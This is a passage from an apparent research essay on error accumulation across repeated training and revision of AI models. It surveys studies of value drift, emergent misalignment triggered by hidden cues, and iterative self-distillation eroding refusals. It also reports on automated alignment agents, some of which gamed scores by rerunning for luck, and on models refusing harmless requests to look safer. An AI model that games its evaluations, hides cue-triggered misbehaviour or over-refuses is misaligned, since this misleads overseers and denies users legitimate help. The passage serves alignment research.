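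The threshold can also rise if a repair only teaches the system to pass the test that exposed its flaw, as Gillen feared in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. The error would then have to become larger, or appear elsewhere, before anyone noticed it again. Overseers who compare each version only with the one before will see changes of about 0.02 and may never see the total, which a test against a fixed reference could reveal.

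### A basin with an edge

Correction can also weaken as the error grows, because a system with more flaws may be worse at helping its overseers find them. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a similar effect in the evaluators that choose which updates to keep. If developers revise an evaluator using outputs it selected earlier, its blind spots may get worse from round to round. A fixed bias in the evaluator would mainly add to b, while an evaluator that drifts along with the system causes a to rise with the error.

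Suppose a equals 0.8 + 0.2 × error for errors above zero. The system then keeps about 80 per cent of a very small error each round, and corrects none of an error of 1. With b = 0.02 and no noise, the error now stays the same from one round to the next at two values, 0.11 and 0.89. Any error below 0.89 moves towards 0.11, and any error above 0.89 keeps growing, so 0.89 is the edge of the basin. The edge is below 1, the point where correction stops, because between 0.89 and 1 the system corrects less error each round than the bias adds.

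The edge of the basin is hard to see because error changes slowly near it at first. A system that starts with an error of 0.8 is inside the basin, and its error falls to 0.79 after one round. A system that starts at 1 is outside, and its error rises to 1.02. That error takes twelve rounds to double, but only three more to exceed 6. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* claims that real degradation can follow this pattern, seeming manageable until it crosses a critical threshold.

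The basin can also disappear. As the bias rises, the two stationary points move towards each other, and at b = 0.05 they meet at an error of 0.5. With any larger bias the error never settles, so even a system that starts out perfect will drift without limit. Developers who made training slightly less accurate to save money could push the bias past 0.05 without changing how willing the system is to accept correction. Christiano's argument is mainly about that willingness, but whether a basin exists depends equally on the size of the new errors.

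With noise, a system inside the basin can cross the edge by chance. If s is 0.05, errors near the stable point have a standard deviation of about 0.09 and the edge is more than eight standard deviations away, so the risk is negligible. If s is 0.2, the edge is only about two standard deviations away, and most systems would cross it over many rounds. The risk then depends less on the average round than on how bad an occasional round can be.

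### Many directions at once

A system's values can differ from the target in many ways, each with its own a, and the system will drift without limit if even one of them goes uncorrected. Suppose ten independent traits each have a bias of 0.02, and the overseers correct half of the error in nine of them every round but none in the tenth. After 50 rounds, the nine traits each have an error of 0.04, while the tenth has an error of 1. The average error is below 0.14, which might satisfy anyone who looked only at a summary score.

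The traits may also affect one another. A model that avoids disagreement may draft proposals that play down its faults, and a model that plays down its faults gets less correction for avoiding disagreement. Suppose that readiness to disagree and willingness to report faults each lose a fifth of their own error in every round but pick up 30 per cent of the other's error. If both errors start at 0.1, each will be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.11 after one round, and both will keep growing by 10 per cent a round. Tests of either trait alone would show its error shrinking as long as the other trait was right. With several traits, a becomes a matrix, and errors die out only if all its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks errors along certain directions, have a size below 1.

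Critics of the basin argument have built a general objection on this. A neural network with a million weights can change in a million directions. For corrigibility to have a broad basin, the system must return to it after a disturbance in any of those directions, and each additional direction makes that less likely. Even if every direction had a 99.999 per cent chance of being stable, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were would be about 1 in 22,000. Disturbances can also combine, since one change might affect the system's understanding of what people want, its grasp of how they communicate and its ability to monitor itself.

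The calculation assumes that the directions are independent. One reply is that the same reasoning would prove that valleys don't exist, since the lowest point of a valley must be lower than the ground in every direction around it. Valleys exist because the same geological processes shape the ground on all sides. Similarly, a single disposition to notice and report departures from what the overseers want could correct errors in many directions, in which case we could infer little from the number of directions.

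Another reply is that training and self-modification are likely to change a system in comparatively few directions, because most possible changes to the weights would make it worse at everything. If there were only 20 likely directions, each with a 99 per cent chance of being stable, the chance that all of them were stable would be about 82 per cent, even if they were independent.

The critics answer that a network reliably becomes better at prediction in all its millions of directions, but only because training measures prediction error and reduces it. Nobody has a comparable measure of corrigibility. Its stability therefore depends on the system monitoring itself, and some changes will damage that monitoring. A defender can say that an intelligent system won't choose such changes, just as most people would refuse a pill that made them slightly more willing to commit murder. But the danger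 in revision rounds comes from the residual, which the system didn't choose.

The objection shows that anyone who argues for a basin needs a mechanism that covers all the likely directions. It doesn't show that a basin is improbable, because it assumes an independence that nobody has a reason to expect. Updates occupy few directions, which leaves fewer to check. But if every round of training pushes the system in the same few directions, errors there will behave more like bias than like noise, and bias accumulates faster.

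### A parallel from imitation learning

Accumulating error is a known problem in imitation learning, where a program is trained to copy an expert. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studied programs that learned to drive in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros. In the ordinary method, the program learns from situations that the expert got into. An expert driver stays near the middle of the track, so the program sees few examples of what to do at the edge. After one mistake, it may be in a position it has no training for, where it makes another.

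The number of mistakes can then grow with the square of the horizon, the number of steps in the task. Suppose that the program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erring at each step in familiar situations and never recovers after its first mistake. In a task of 100 steps, a mistake at the first step can spoil all 100, a mistake at the second can spoil 99, and so on. Multiplying each of these numbers by 1/1,000 and adding the results gives about 5 expected mistakes. Doubling the task to 200 steps quadruples the total to about 20. The theorem's upper limit is the error rate times the square of the number of steps, and Ross and colleagues note that errors do grow this fast in some problems.

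Their remedy, DAgger, lets the program drive and has the expert state the right action for each situation the program reached, including those at the edge of the track. The developers add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain the program, and repeat. After enough repetitions, the extra mistakes are at most proportional to the number of steps. The constant of proportionality is the most mistakes that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, the constant is small. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, the constant may be as large as the number of steps, and the extra mistakes can again grow quadratically.

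The equation for revision rounds produces the same pattern when we add up the error over all rounds instead of looking only at the last. With a = 1 and b = 0.02, the mean errors add up to 4.2 over 20 rounds and 16.4 over 40, about four times as much. With a = 0.8, the totals are 1.6 and 3.6, slightly more than double. In both settings, correction keeps the accumulated harm roughly in proportion to time.

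Errors don't always grow quadratically. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding as milder when the program chooses from a list of separate actions, and cites recent work in which changing only the training objective removed the harmful dependence on the horizon. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, errors can grow exponentially with the horizon for a broad class of learning methods, and that longer demonstrations don't help. Dispositions such as candour also vary by degrees, but these proofs concern the control of physical systems, and nobody has shown that they apply to dispositions.

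The practical lesson of DAgger does apply here. Overseers should judge the current model in the situations it now creates. If the candour model has begun to draft vaguer proposals, overseers need to practise on those, because the original model's clear proposals don't contain the new problem.

The guarantee is harder to transfer. In the racing game, the expert's idea of good driving stays the same however badly the program drives, but overseers may change their minds about candour because of what the model has told them, and they may not know the right answer to some questions. A driving mistake also leaves the program's weights unchanged, whereas an error in a revision round becomes part of the model's weights. When a car leaves the track, the expert can take the wheel and steer it back within seconds. Overseers can take over a conversation from a model that has drifted, but to repair the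 model they have to retrain it by the same imperfect process that caused the error.

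## What one round of training changes besides the approved revision

Researchers have measured what one round of training changes, but their results seldom give both the bias and the noise in the equation. Developers could estimate both by training the same starting model on the same approved revision many times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. The average unapproved change is the bias, and the spread between runs is the noise. With the invented values b = 0.02 and s = 0.05, they would need about 25 runs for the average to be two standard errors from zero. Most researchers can't afford to repeat training that often, so the evidence of bias is mostly indirect. It comes from seeing the same side effect in different models, with different data or under different training methods.

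### Opinions that nobody set out to teach

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions that language models express through two stages of training. In supervised finetuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, which usually comes afterwards, it learns to favour whichever of two answers was marked as better. Training started from four base models, which had only learned to predict text: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion.

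The researchers measured values with 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At intervals during training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. When two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers, agreement was 92 per cent. The method measures what a model says about contested questions, which may differ from how it acts.

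Supervised finetuning changed these opinions quickly. The team used two popular datasets, WildChat, a set of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, and Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks. People use both mainly to teach models to follow instructions. Yet on immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of the smaller Llama model's answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the supportive share by 15 points. The data explain this difference, since 72 per cent of the relevant examples the team sampled from WildChat were neutral, while 67 per cent of those from Alpaca were supportive. Scores on general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning did not fall, so testing ability alone would not have revealed the changes in opinion.

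This residual looks like bias, and its direction comes from the data. If developers produce the examples the same way in every revision round, they should expect it to recur. Changing the source between rounds might cancel some of the errors, as the slants of WildChat and Alpaca might partly cancel each other.

A finished chatbot probably moves less than a base model, which has no settled way of answering. Preference optimisation did move the models less. Bhatia and colleagues applied three algorithms (PPO, DPO and SimPO) to two standard datasets and described the resulting change in values as minimal. They attribute this to the datasets' answer pairs, in which the better and worse answers mostly differ in style and express much the same values. Still, in all nine results they tabulate for one dataset, covering three algorithms on three topics, the neutral share falls by between 5 and 24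 points and the supportive share rises. They make no claim about this pattern, and the results are not independent because they share a dataset, but random noise would be unlikely to produce it.

The team then built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers on immigration as better, DPO raised the small Llama model's support by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO did not change it. PPO penalises a model for moving away from a saved copy of itself, and weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. When the team marked the opposing answers as better, against the model's existing leaning, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition.

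Overseers could therefore approve one revision, supply one set of examples, and get three different trained effects. A residual can also come from training that does too little. Suppose the overseers approve two more points of candour in each round and get one. The model moves in the right direction each time, but its drift grows by one point per round. This shortfall is at least in the trait they are testing. Bhatia and colleagues trace the partial shift to the formula that DPO optimises. A model may also act during training to preserve its current values, which would make the residual systematic too.

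### Narrow training with broad effects

The opinions in *Value Drifts* resembled those in the training data, but training can also change behaviour in areas the data doesn't cover. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on programming tasks whose example answers contained insecure code. The resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In the original experiment's control, described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), most of the broad effect disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course. The model seems to have generalised from what the examples implied about the person or assistant writing them, although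 researchers still disagree about the explanation.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report the widest set of measurements in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They finetuned eight openly available models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, such as incorrect financial advice. They then used 3,202 items to test for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, leaving out any item from the same domain as the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase in the behaviour, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate.

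Averaged over the datasets, the change ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The researchers suspect that their finetuning method reached too little of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture to have much effect. Of the 64 averages, one for each model and behaviour, only one is below zero (-0.001). The changes therefore don't appear to be random, since random changes would have made some behaviours better and others worse.

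The researchers trained each model only once per dataset, so we can't tell how much of any one number was luck. They also chose datasets that were known to do harm. For 12 of the 13, they trained a matching model on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no shift. An approved revision will usually resemble the good answers more than the bad ones. The study is therefore evidence about the direction of unapproved changes when something is wrong with the examples, and it gives no reason to think that every round of training makes a model broadly worse.

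But well-meant training can also have side effects, as in the earlier experiments on warmth. In the constitution, Askell and colleagues say that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour "often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is". Their example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't serve the person. Claude might learn from this rule that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to. They offer this as their present understanding and give no measurements.

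*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers some evidence about why the effects share a direction. It reports that four unrelated kinds of bad training data all act through the same small set of directions in a model's internal activity, which exist before finetuning starts. Removing these directions throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no finetuning made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains made the effect larger, though it should have diluted the effect if each domain had pushed the model in its own direction.

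Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question before narrow finetuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule, but found no strong example of a run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned in general. Both results suggest that the model and the data partly determine the side effect before training begins. Overseers therefore have less reason to expect errors to cancel, but a better chance of finding them in advance. If candour training reliably lowers readiness to disagree by a point, developers can add examples of firm disagreement before they start.

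But such additions can hide a side effect without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard test questions. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data, the rate rose to 25 per cent. Reducing the insecure code to 20 per cent of the mixture lowered this rate only to 22.3 per cent. These figures are averages over three training runs with different seeds.

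An everyday topic can also act as the cue. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The trained GPT-4o answered the standard questions properly. When told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time, but it gave none when the user was bored on a road trip. Even after corrective training on as many as 10,000 examples of good conversation, models first trained on insecure code could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from code.

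Gillen's worry about repairs that teach a model to pass a test applies here. If the examples that taught candour were all about medicine, the new model might contradict mistaken users about history and geography, and defer to them only about medicine. Overseers would therefore have to test for side effects both in contexts that resemble the training data and in unrelated ones. Otherwise they could record a residual of zero when one remains undetected, and carry it into the next round.

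### Side effects of automated repairs

In all these experiments, people designed the training. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had models design it, which is closer to a revision round. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed and carried out repairs to small open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each of ten failures, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote a short paper describing its method and submitted its code to a monitor, also a Claude model. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents then built on one another's results.

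They knew which benchmarks counted towards the score but never saw the test questions, and a further benchmark stayed hidden from them altogether:

| Failure | Benchmarks that set the score | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench |
| Jailbreaks | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
| Prompt injection | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | InjecAgent |
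| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games |
| Deception | MASK | DeceptionBench |
| Hallucination | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits |
| Social bias | Gender in letters and biographies, racial stereotypes | Scenes with WinoBias occupations |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | GDPR part of PrivaCI-Bench |
| Reward hacking | Revealed rewards, rubric tampering | MACHIAVELLI, reward against ethics |
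| Concealing uncertainty | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, stated confidence, AbstentionBench | SciQ |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The number of benchmarks mattered. When agents worked on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model processes) with only one benchmark to improve, the winning method closed 71 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on it. It closed 2 per cent of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 12 per cent on a third. If overseers had approved a revision to resist hidden instructions, training would have taught the model to resist only the kind found in the first benchmark.

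To check for side effects, Chen and colleagues tested each repaired model on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and following precise instructions (IFEval). They rejected a method if any score fell below the untrained model's by more than sampling error could explain. Knowledge scores held steady or improved for eight of the ten reported methods, and mathematics scores for seven. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Every fall was within its confidence interval, so every method passed. With 200 test prompts, the check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

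Any one of these falls could be noise. But if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten repairs would produce falls only about once in a thousand times. The repairs aren't fully independent, because they used only five different models and the same 200 prompts, but the pattern still suggests a bias. A check that examines each round alone would miss this bias.

Two larger experiments, on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, tested whether repairing one failure made another worse, which the main experiments hadn't done. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, trying to improve ten safety traits at once. These traits differed somewhat from those in the main experiments. Another model held 548 adversarial conversations with each trained version and scored it on every trait. The traits rarely conflicted much. On the smaller model, 116 of 340 versions improved on all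 ten. Harmful uplift, meaning useful help with dangerous tasks, got worse in 135 versions and concealing uncertainty in only 6, but nearly all these declines were too small to be statistically significant.

The larger side effect was that models refused more harmless requests. The researchers had expected this, since refusing more is the easiest way to look safer, and they rejected any version that clearly refused more than the original model. This check accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections on the smaller model and contributed to 84 of 90 on the larger one. The highest-scoring version of the smaller model failed it, even though its safety score was more than twice that of the version eventually selected.

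Here the search for a better score produces the bias. The agents tried hundreds of versions, and those that refused more tended to score higher, so the highest-scoring version that passed was likely to be close to the cut-off. On both models, the winner's average refusal score was slightly above the cut-off, and it passed only because its margin of error extended down to it. This kind of check limits the residual in one round but does not eliminate it, and if the developers reset the cut-off to each new model's level, the next round could add a little more.

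Searching also lets random noise inflate scores, because the noise doesn't average out when agents keep only their best run. Chen and colleagues warn that the winning scores are too high for this reason, since each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. Some agents exploited the noise deliberately. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported method.

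In the part of the study most like a revision round, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, raised the alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. A method was disqualified if it significantly worsened any of the ten failures, or if it increased needless refusals or the model's awareness of being tested. These checks were broader than those in the main experiments. The researchers didn't test whether such gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they didn't let the repaired model propose the next repair.

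### What Anthropic discloses about its own revisions

Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith are the lead authors of the January 2026 constitution, and Claude models contributed comments and draft text. Anthropic says it wants to know if Claude disagrees with any of the document after reflection, and it hopes to develop more formal ways of asking. Askell and colleagues also suggest that future versions may contain contributions from the model being trained. Commenting on the text is different from having the authority to amend it, and Askell and colleagues present the document as Anthropic's statement of its own intentions.

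Claude contributes more to training than to drafting the constitution. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's post announcing the document, the company uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce many kinds of training data. These include material that helps a model learn the text, conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic can use all of these to train later versions of Claude.

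An existing residual can pass into the next model through each of these tasks. A Claude model with the hesitation from the candour example might write few conversations in which an assistant contradicts anyone. Thousands of examples from that model would share its slant, much as the examples in Alpaca shared a supportive slant. Human review could remove some of the slant. The post gives no figures for how much of the data Claude produces or how much of it people check.

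Anthropic warns that Claude may not match the constitution and promises to report departures in places such as its system cards, which describe a new model and its test results. Overseers can learn from these reports how far a model is from the text, which is close to what they need to estimate drift. The reports are less useful for estimating the residual of one revision, because a new model may differ from the last in its pretraining data, size and other training as well as in its constitution, and any of these differences could cause a departure.

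The January revision would have been a good opportunity to compare behaviour directly before and after a revision. It replaced a list of separate principles with a long document that explains its reasons, because Anthropic had come to believe that models generalise better from explanations than from bare instructions. The announcement gives reasons for this change but reports no such comparison and refers to none elsewhere. To measure the residual, Anthropic would have to train several copies of one starting model on the old text and several on the new, then test them on the traits the revision was supposed to leave unchanged.

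## Repeated training on a model's own outputs

The measurements so far all stop after one round. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the data that repaired a more capable model, but nobody had the repaired model write the next batch. Two studies from 2026 repeatedly trained models on their own outputs, and their results seem to conflict. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, planted traits in models and found that the traits usually faded or stayed as they were. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that models that had refused most harmful requests complied with nearly all of them after a few passes over 20 prompts.

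### Seven planted traits

Roe and colleagues studied seven traits: sycophancy, misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, a mystical, effusive tone they call "bliss", pessimism about NVIDIA stock, and a habit of giving reckless advice, which they label misalignment. They finetuned a model on a small set of examples of one trait and called the result the seed model. The seed model then wrote new text, which they used to train the next model, and they repeated this process for several cycles.

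GPT-4o-mini gave each model's answers to 12 questions two scores from 1 to 100, one for the trait and one for coherence. A run counted as amplifying if, at the fourth cycle or later, the trait score was at least 15 points above the seed model's. This margin keeps most scoring noise out of the count. But a seed model scoring above 85 could never count as amplifying, and the researchers built some of their seed models to score at least 80.

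In most of the experiments, the models learned by imitating either chat answers or free-standing documents. This was reset training, so a trait could pass from one model to the next only through the text. In the document experiments, the team tested three of the traits on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The trait grew stronger in 12 of 270 runs: five for bliss, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for misalignment. In the clearest cases, each model wrote only 30 documents for its successor. When each wrote 50, the same traits held steady or faded.

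The chat experiments were just as sensitive to small changes. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers trained the seed model on 24 examples and each later model on 30 or 40. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. More data made the outcome steadier but didn't make the trait grow. With enough seed examples and at least a few hundred chat answers per cycle, bliss stayed roughly constant, in some runs for 20 cycles.

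To find out how much of the growth was luck, the team reran chat configurations that had amplified a trait, changing only the random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 reruns that kept the original seed model, but in only 1 of 170 when the seed model was also retrained. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the retrained seed models never acquired the trait, which left nothing to amplify. Getting a suitable seed model was largely a matter of luck. For hopelessness, going from 14 seed examples to 16 could raise the seed model's score from about 5 to about 40, and two more examples raised it past 80. But the growth that followed was fairly dependable for this trait, recurring in 20 of 30 reruns that kept the original seed model.

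Roe and colleagues welcome fading, and it does help when a harmful trait has gone unnoticed. But approved revisions are also trained into the model, so they can fade too. If overseers raise the candour model from 5 to 7 and it returns to 5 in later rounds, it has drifted two points from the approved target. Reset training carries this risk in every round because it starts again from the original weights, which never contained the revision, so the model can regain it only from the data.

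### Preference training with and without resets

Amplification became common when Roe and colleagues switched from imitation to preference optimisation, using DPO. A fixed rule, not a person or model, marked the latest model's answer in each pair as better and the original model's as worse, to imitate users who always prefer the newest version. The main experiment used carried-forward training.

Under these conditions, bliss grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and superstitious optimism grew in most settings, while misalignment barely changed. In some runs, the trait kept growing until its score reached the top of the scale. All the preference results the team shows come from one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

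A model trained to imitate an older model stops learning once it writes like the older model. Preference pairs indicate only a direction of change, so they don't set a point where learning stops. Suppose that the original model hedges once per answer, the seed model hedges three times, and one cycle of preference training can add about two hedges. If each cycle starts from the previous model's weights, beginning with the seed model, the first new model hedges five times per answer and the second seven times. If every cycle starts from the original weights, each new model hedges three times, however many cycles there are.

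The numbers are invented, but the experiment's results were similar. When the team reset the weights each time, the traits mostly stayed level. The exception was training on a large dataset with a learning rate that didn't decline, and even then the score stopped rising after the second cycle.

The seeding was so weak that the trait scores in the early cycles were close to those of the untouched model. Anyone who tested the models at that point would have found almost nothing to correct, yet the trait later grew to an extreme. The trait also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two versions back. A small difference between one version and the next was enough to keep the trait moving in the same direction, even though the original model no longer supplied any training data.

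However, resetting the weights also changed the reference model in DPO, which includes a penalty for moving too far from that reference. Roe and colleagues used the model that began each cycle as the reference. This was always the original model in reset training, but it was the previous version in carried-forward training, where the penalty therefore limited the size of each step but not the total distance. The team didn't try carrying the weights forward while keeping the original model as the reference, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the weights and how much from the penalty.

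Carrying the weights forward wasn't enough by itself to cause amplification. When the team ran imitation training without resets, they found no clear case of amplification on documents. On chat answers, hopelessness grew in 16 of 30 reruns that kept the seed model, compared with 20 of 30 when they reset the weights each time.

As a defence, developers could go back to the original weights before each round of preference training. In their summary for the online forum LessWrong, also titled *iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, members of the team call this "likely unrealistic" because developers who reset a model can't build on earlier improvements. In revision rounds, they would have to train all approved revisions into the original model again each time. That might be practical for ten revisions written as text, but it gets harder as the list grows, and each retraining introduces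 its own residuals.

### A harmless cue and a moving teacher

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used self-distillation, a method for making the effect of an instruction permanent. A model usually answers differently if its prompt includes extra text, such as a hint or a user's comment. Acting as its own teacher, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) with the extra text in its prompt. Developers then train the same model to make those predictions without the text. In the recursive version, the updated model becomes the teacher for the next update.

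The team started with two models of 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 and Qwen3, and 20 harmful prompts that both models either refused or answered safely. The extra text was a cue that contained no request, either the word "Excellent" or the sentence "I like Owls". Adding either cue to a prompt did not make the untrained models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and sometimes made them less likely to. A third cue, "Do not help with my request", served as a control.

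They then tested the trained models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that doesn't overlap with the 20 prompts. The effect was largest when the model wrote its answers with "Excellent" in its context and then learned to produce them without it. Compliance rose from 26 to 94 per cent for Phi-4 and from 31 to 97 per cent for Qwen3. In a milder version, the model wrote its answers without the cue, and the teacher used the cue only when scoring them token by token. Compliance then reached 47 to 57 per cent. The owl sentence had similar effects, raising compliance to as much as 89 per cent for Phi-4. With the control cue, compliance fell or stayed about the same.

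These are peak values. The researchers tested several stages of each run on separate validation questions, excluded any model that gave nonsense more than 5 per cent of the time, and reported the stage with the highest scores. A model can also comply with a dangerous request without giving useful help. In one variant, Qwen3 complied with 72 per cent of the SORRY-Bench requests but scored only 18 per cent on StrongREJECT, which rates how harmful the answers are.

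Because a fixed cue is an odd kind of feedback, the team also tried a simulated user. Another model played either an enthusiastic learner or a practical person, with instructions to accept refusals. In one setup, the user commented on each answer. These users praised Qwen3 for refusing at the start, but they had to respond positively to every answer, so they also praised it once it began to comply. Its compliance rose from 31 per cent to as much as 55 per cent. Overseers who approve every version they see would do equally little to keep a model from changing. In the other setup, the user stated a preference beforehand, such as a liking for clear explanations, and never saw the answer. Compliance then reached as much as 64 per cent.

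Larger models lost more of their refusals. When the team repeated the "Excellent" experiment on Qwen3 models of six sizes, compliance fell slightly in the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest (32 billion). Smaller models complied more to begin with, so their compliance had less room to rise, which may explain part of the trend. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models also respond more strongly to text in their prompts, so the same cue affects them more.

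The researchers report that self-distillation on randomly chosen harmless prompts didn't cause misalignment in preliminary trials, but they give no figures. Harmless prompts selected to cause misalignment did so, with compliance reaching 83 per cent for Qwen3. When the researchers instead chose the harmless prompts that their method rated least risky, Phi-4's compliance still rose from 26 to as much as 55 per cent, while Qwen3's fell slightly, so the null result for random prompts may not hold for every model. Including random harmless prompts in the training set gave little protection. When they made up 15 of the 20 training prompts, compliance still reached 72 per cent for Qwen3 and 90 per cent for Phi-4 in the condition with the largest effect.

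To test whether recursion was responsible, the team kept the teacher frozen. The original model, shown the cue, supplied the same 20 safe answers throughout, and compliance did not rise. Ordinary finetuning on those answers slightly reduced compliance. So the cue and the safe answers did not erode the refusals unless the teacher changed along with the student.

### A small shift in the first tokens

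A frozen teacher gives the student a fixed target that it can reach, whereas a moving teacher's target shifts after each update, because the cue then acts on a model that has already absorbed some of its effect. Suppose a model begins its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 99 per cent of the time, or odds of 99 to 1, and a cue cuts those odds by a tenth. With a frozen teacher, the student ends at about 89 to 1 and still begins with a refusal 98.9 per cent of the time. If the teacher moves and each round cuts the odds by another tenth, the odds are about even after 44 rounds.

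Abdel Sadek and colleagues hypothesize that a similar explanation accounts for part of the effect. They found that the updated models' next-token predictions moved steadily away from the original model's, mostly in the first few tokens of the answer. Earlier research had found that safety training mainly affects these opening tokens. If a refusal depends largely on how the answer begins, a small change there could alter the rest of the answer.

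Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, provide some indirect support. They also used self-distillation, but to make models safer, and they gave the teacher cues to refuse. They found that about 8 per cent of tokens accounted for 80 per cent of the difference between student and teacher. Of those tokens, 71 per cent had nothing to do with safety, and many of these were commas, function words or changes of phrasing. A cue therefore changes much more than its meaning would suggest, and ordinary self-distillation trains the student on all of those changes. Liu and colleagues also let the teacher take over answers that the student had begun unsafely. The more the student had written, the less often the teacher could bring the answer back to safety, which fits the idea that the opening matters most.

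The hypothesis doesn't explain why the shift favours compliance. Putting "Excellent" in the prompt didn't make the original models more compliant, and sometimes made them refuse more. If the same effect had just repeated, some models would have become stricter. Either the cue lowers the odds of a refusal too little to show up on a benchmark, as in the invented example, or its effect changes direction as the model changes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also didn't test whether the opening tokens cause the loss of refusals. They could do so by keeping the probabilities of those tokens near their original values during training and checking whether compliance still rose.

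Instability in the method itself may also contribute. Researchers who use self-distillation to improve a model's abilities have found that training is unstable when the teacher is identical to the current student. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that small random fluctuations then grow quickly until training fails, whereas a frozen teacher is stable but limits the student's progress. In *Vision-OPD* (2026), which trains models to see fine detail in images, accuracy fell almost to zero with the current model as teacher, but averaged 79.4 with a frozen teacher and 79.7 with a running average of recent versions. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also stabilises the teacher, either by averaging it over time or by blending it with the initial version.

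Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the arrangement that these papers advise against. Developers who follow that advice might see less erosion, but we can't tell from the papers' accuracy scores, which don't measure refusals. An averaged teacher still changes, but more slowly, so it might delay a steady shift in values without preventing it.

Random instability alone wouldn't explain why the direction of change depended on the cue. The control cue preserved or strengthened refusals, even with a moving teacher. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) deliberately strengthens refusals using a safety cue and a frozen teacher. Self-distillation can therefore weaken or strengthen refusals, and the change can continue when the teacher is moving.

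### Amplification and loss of coherence

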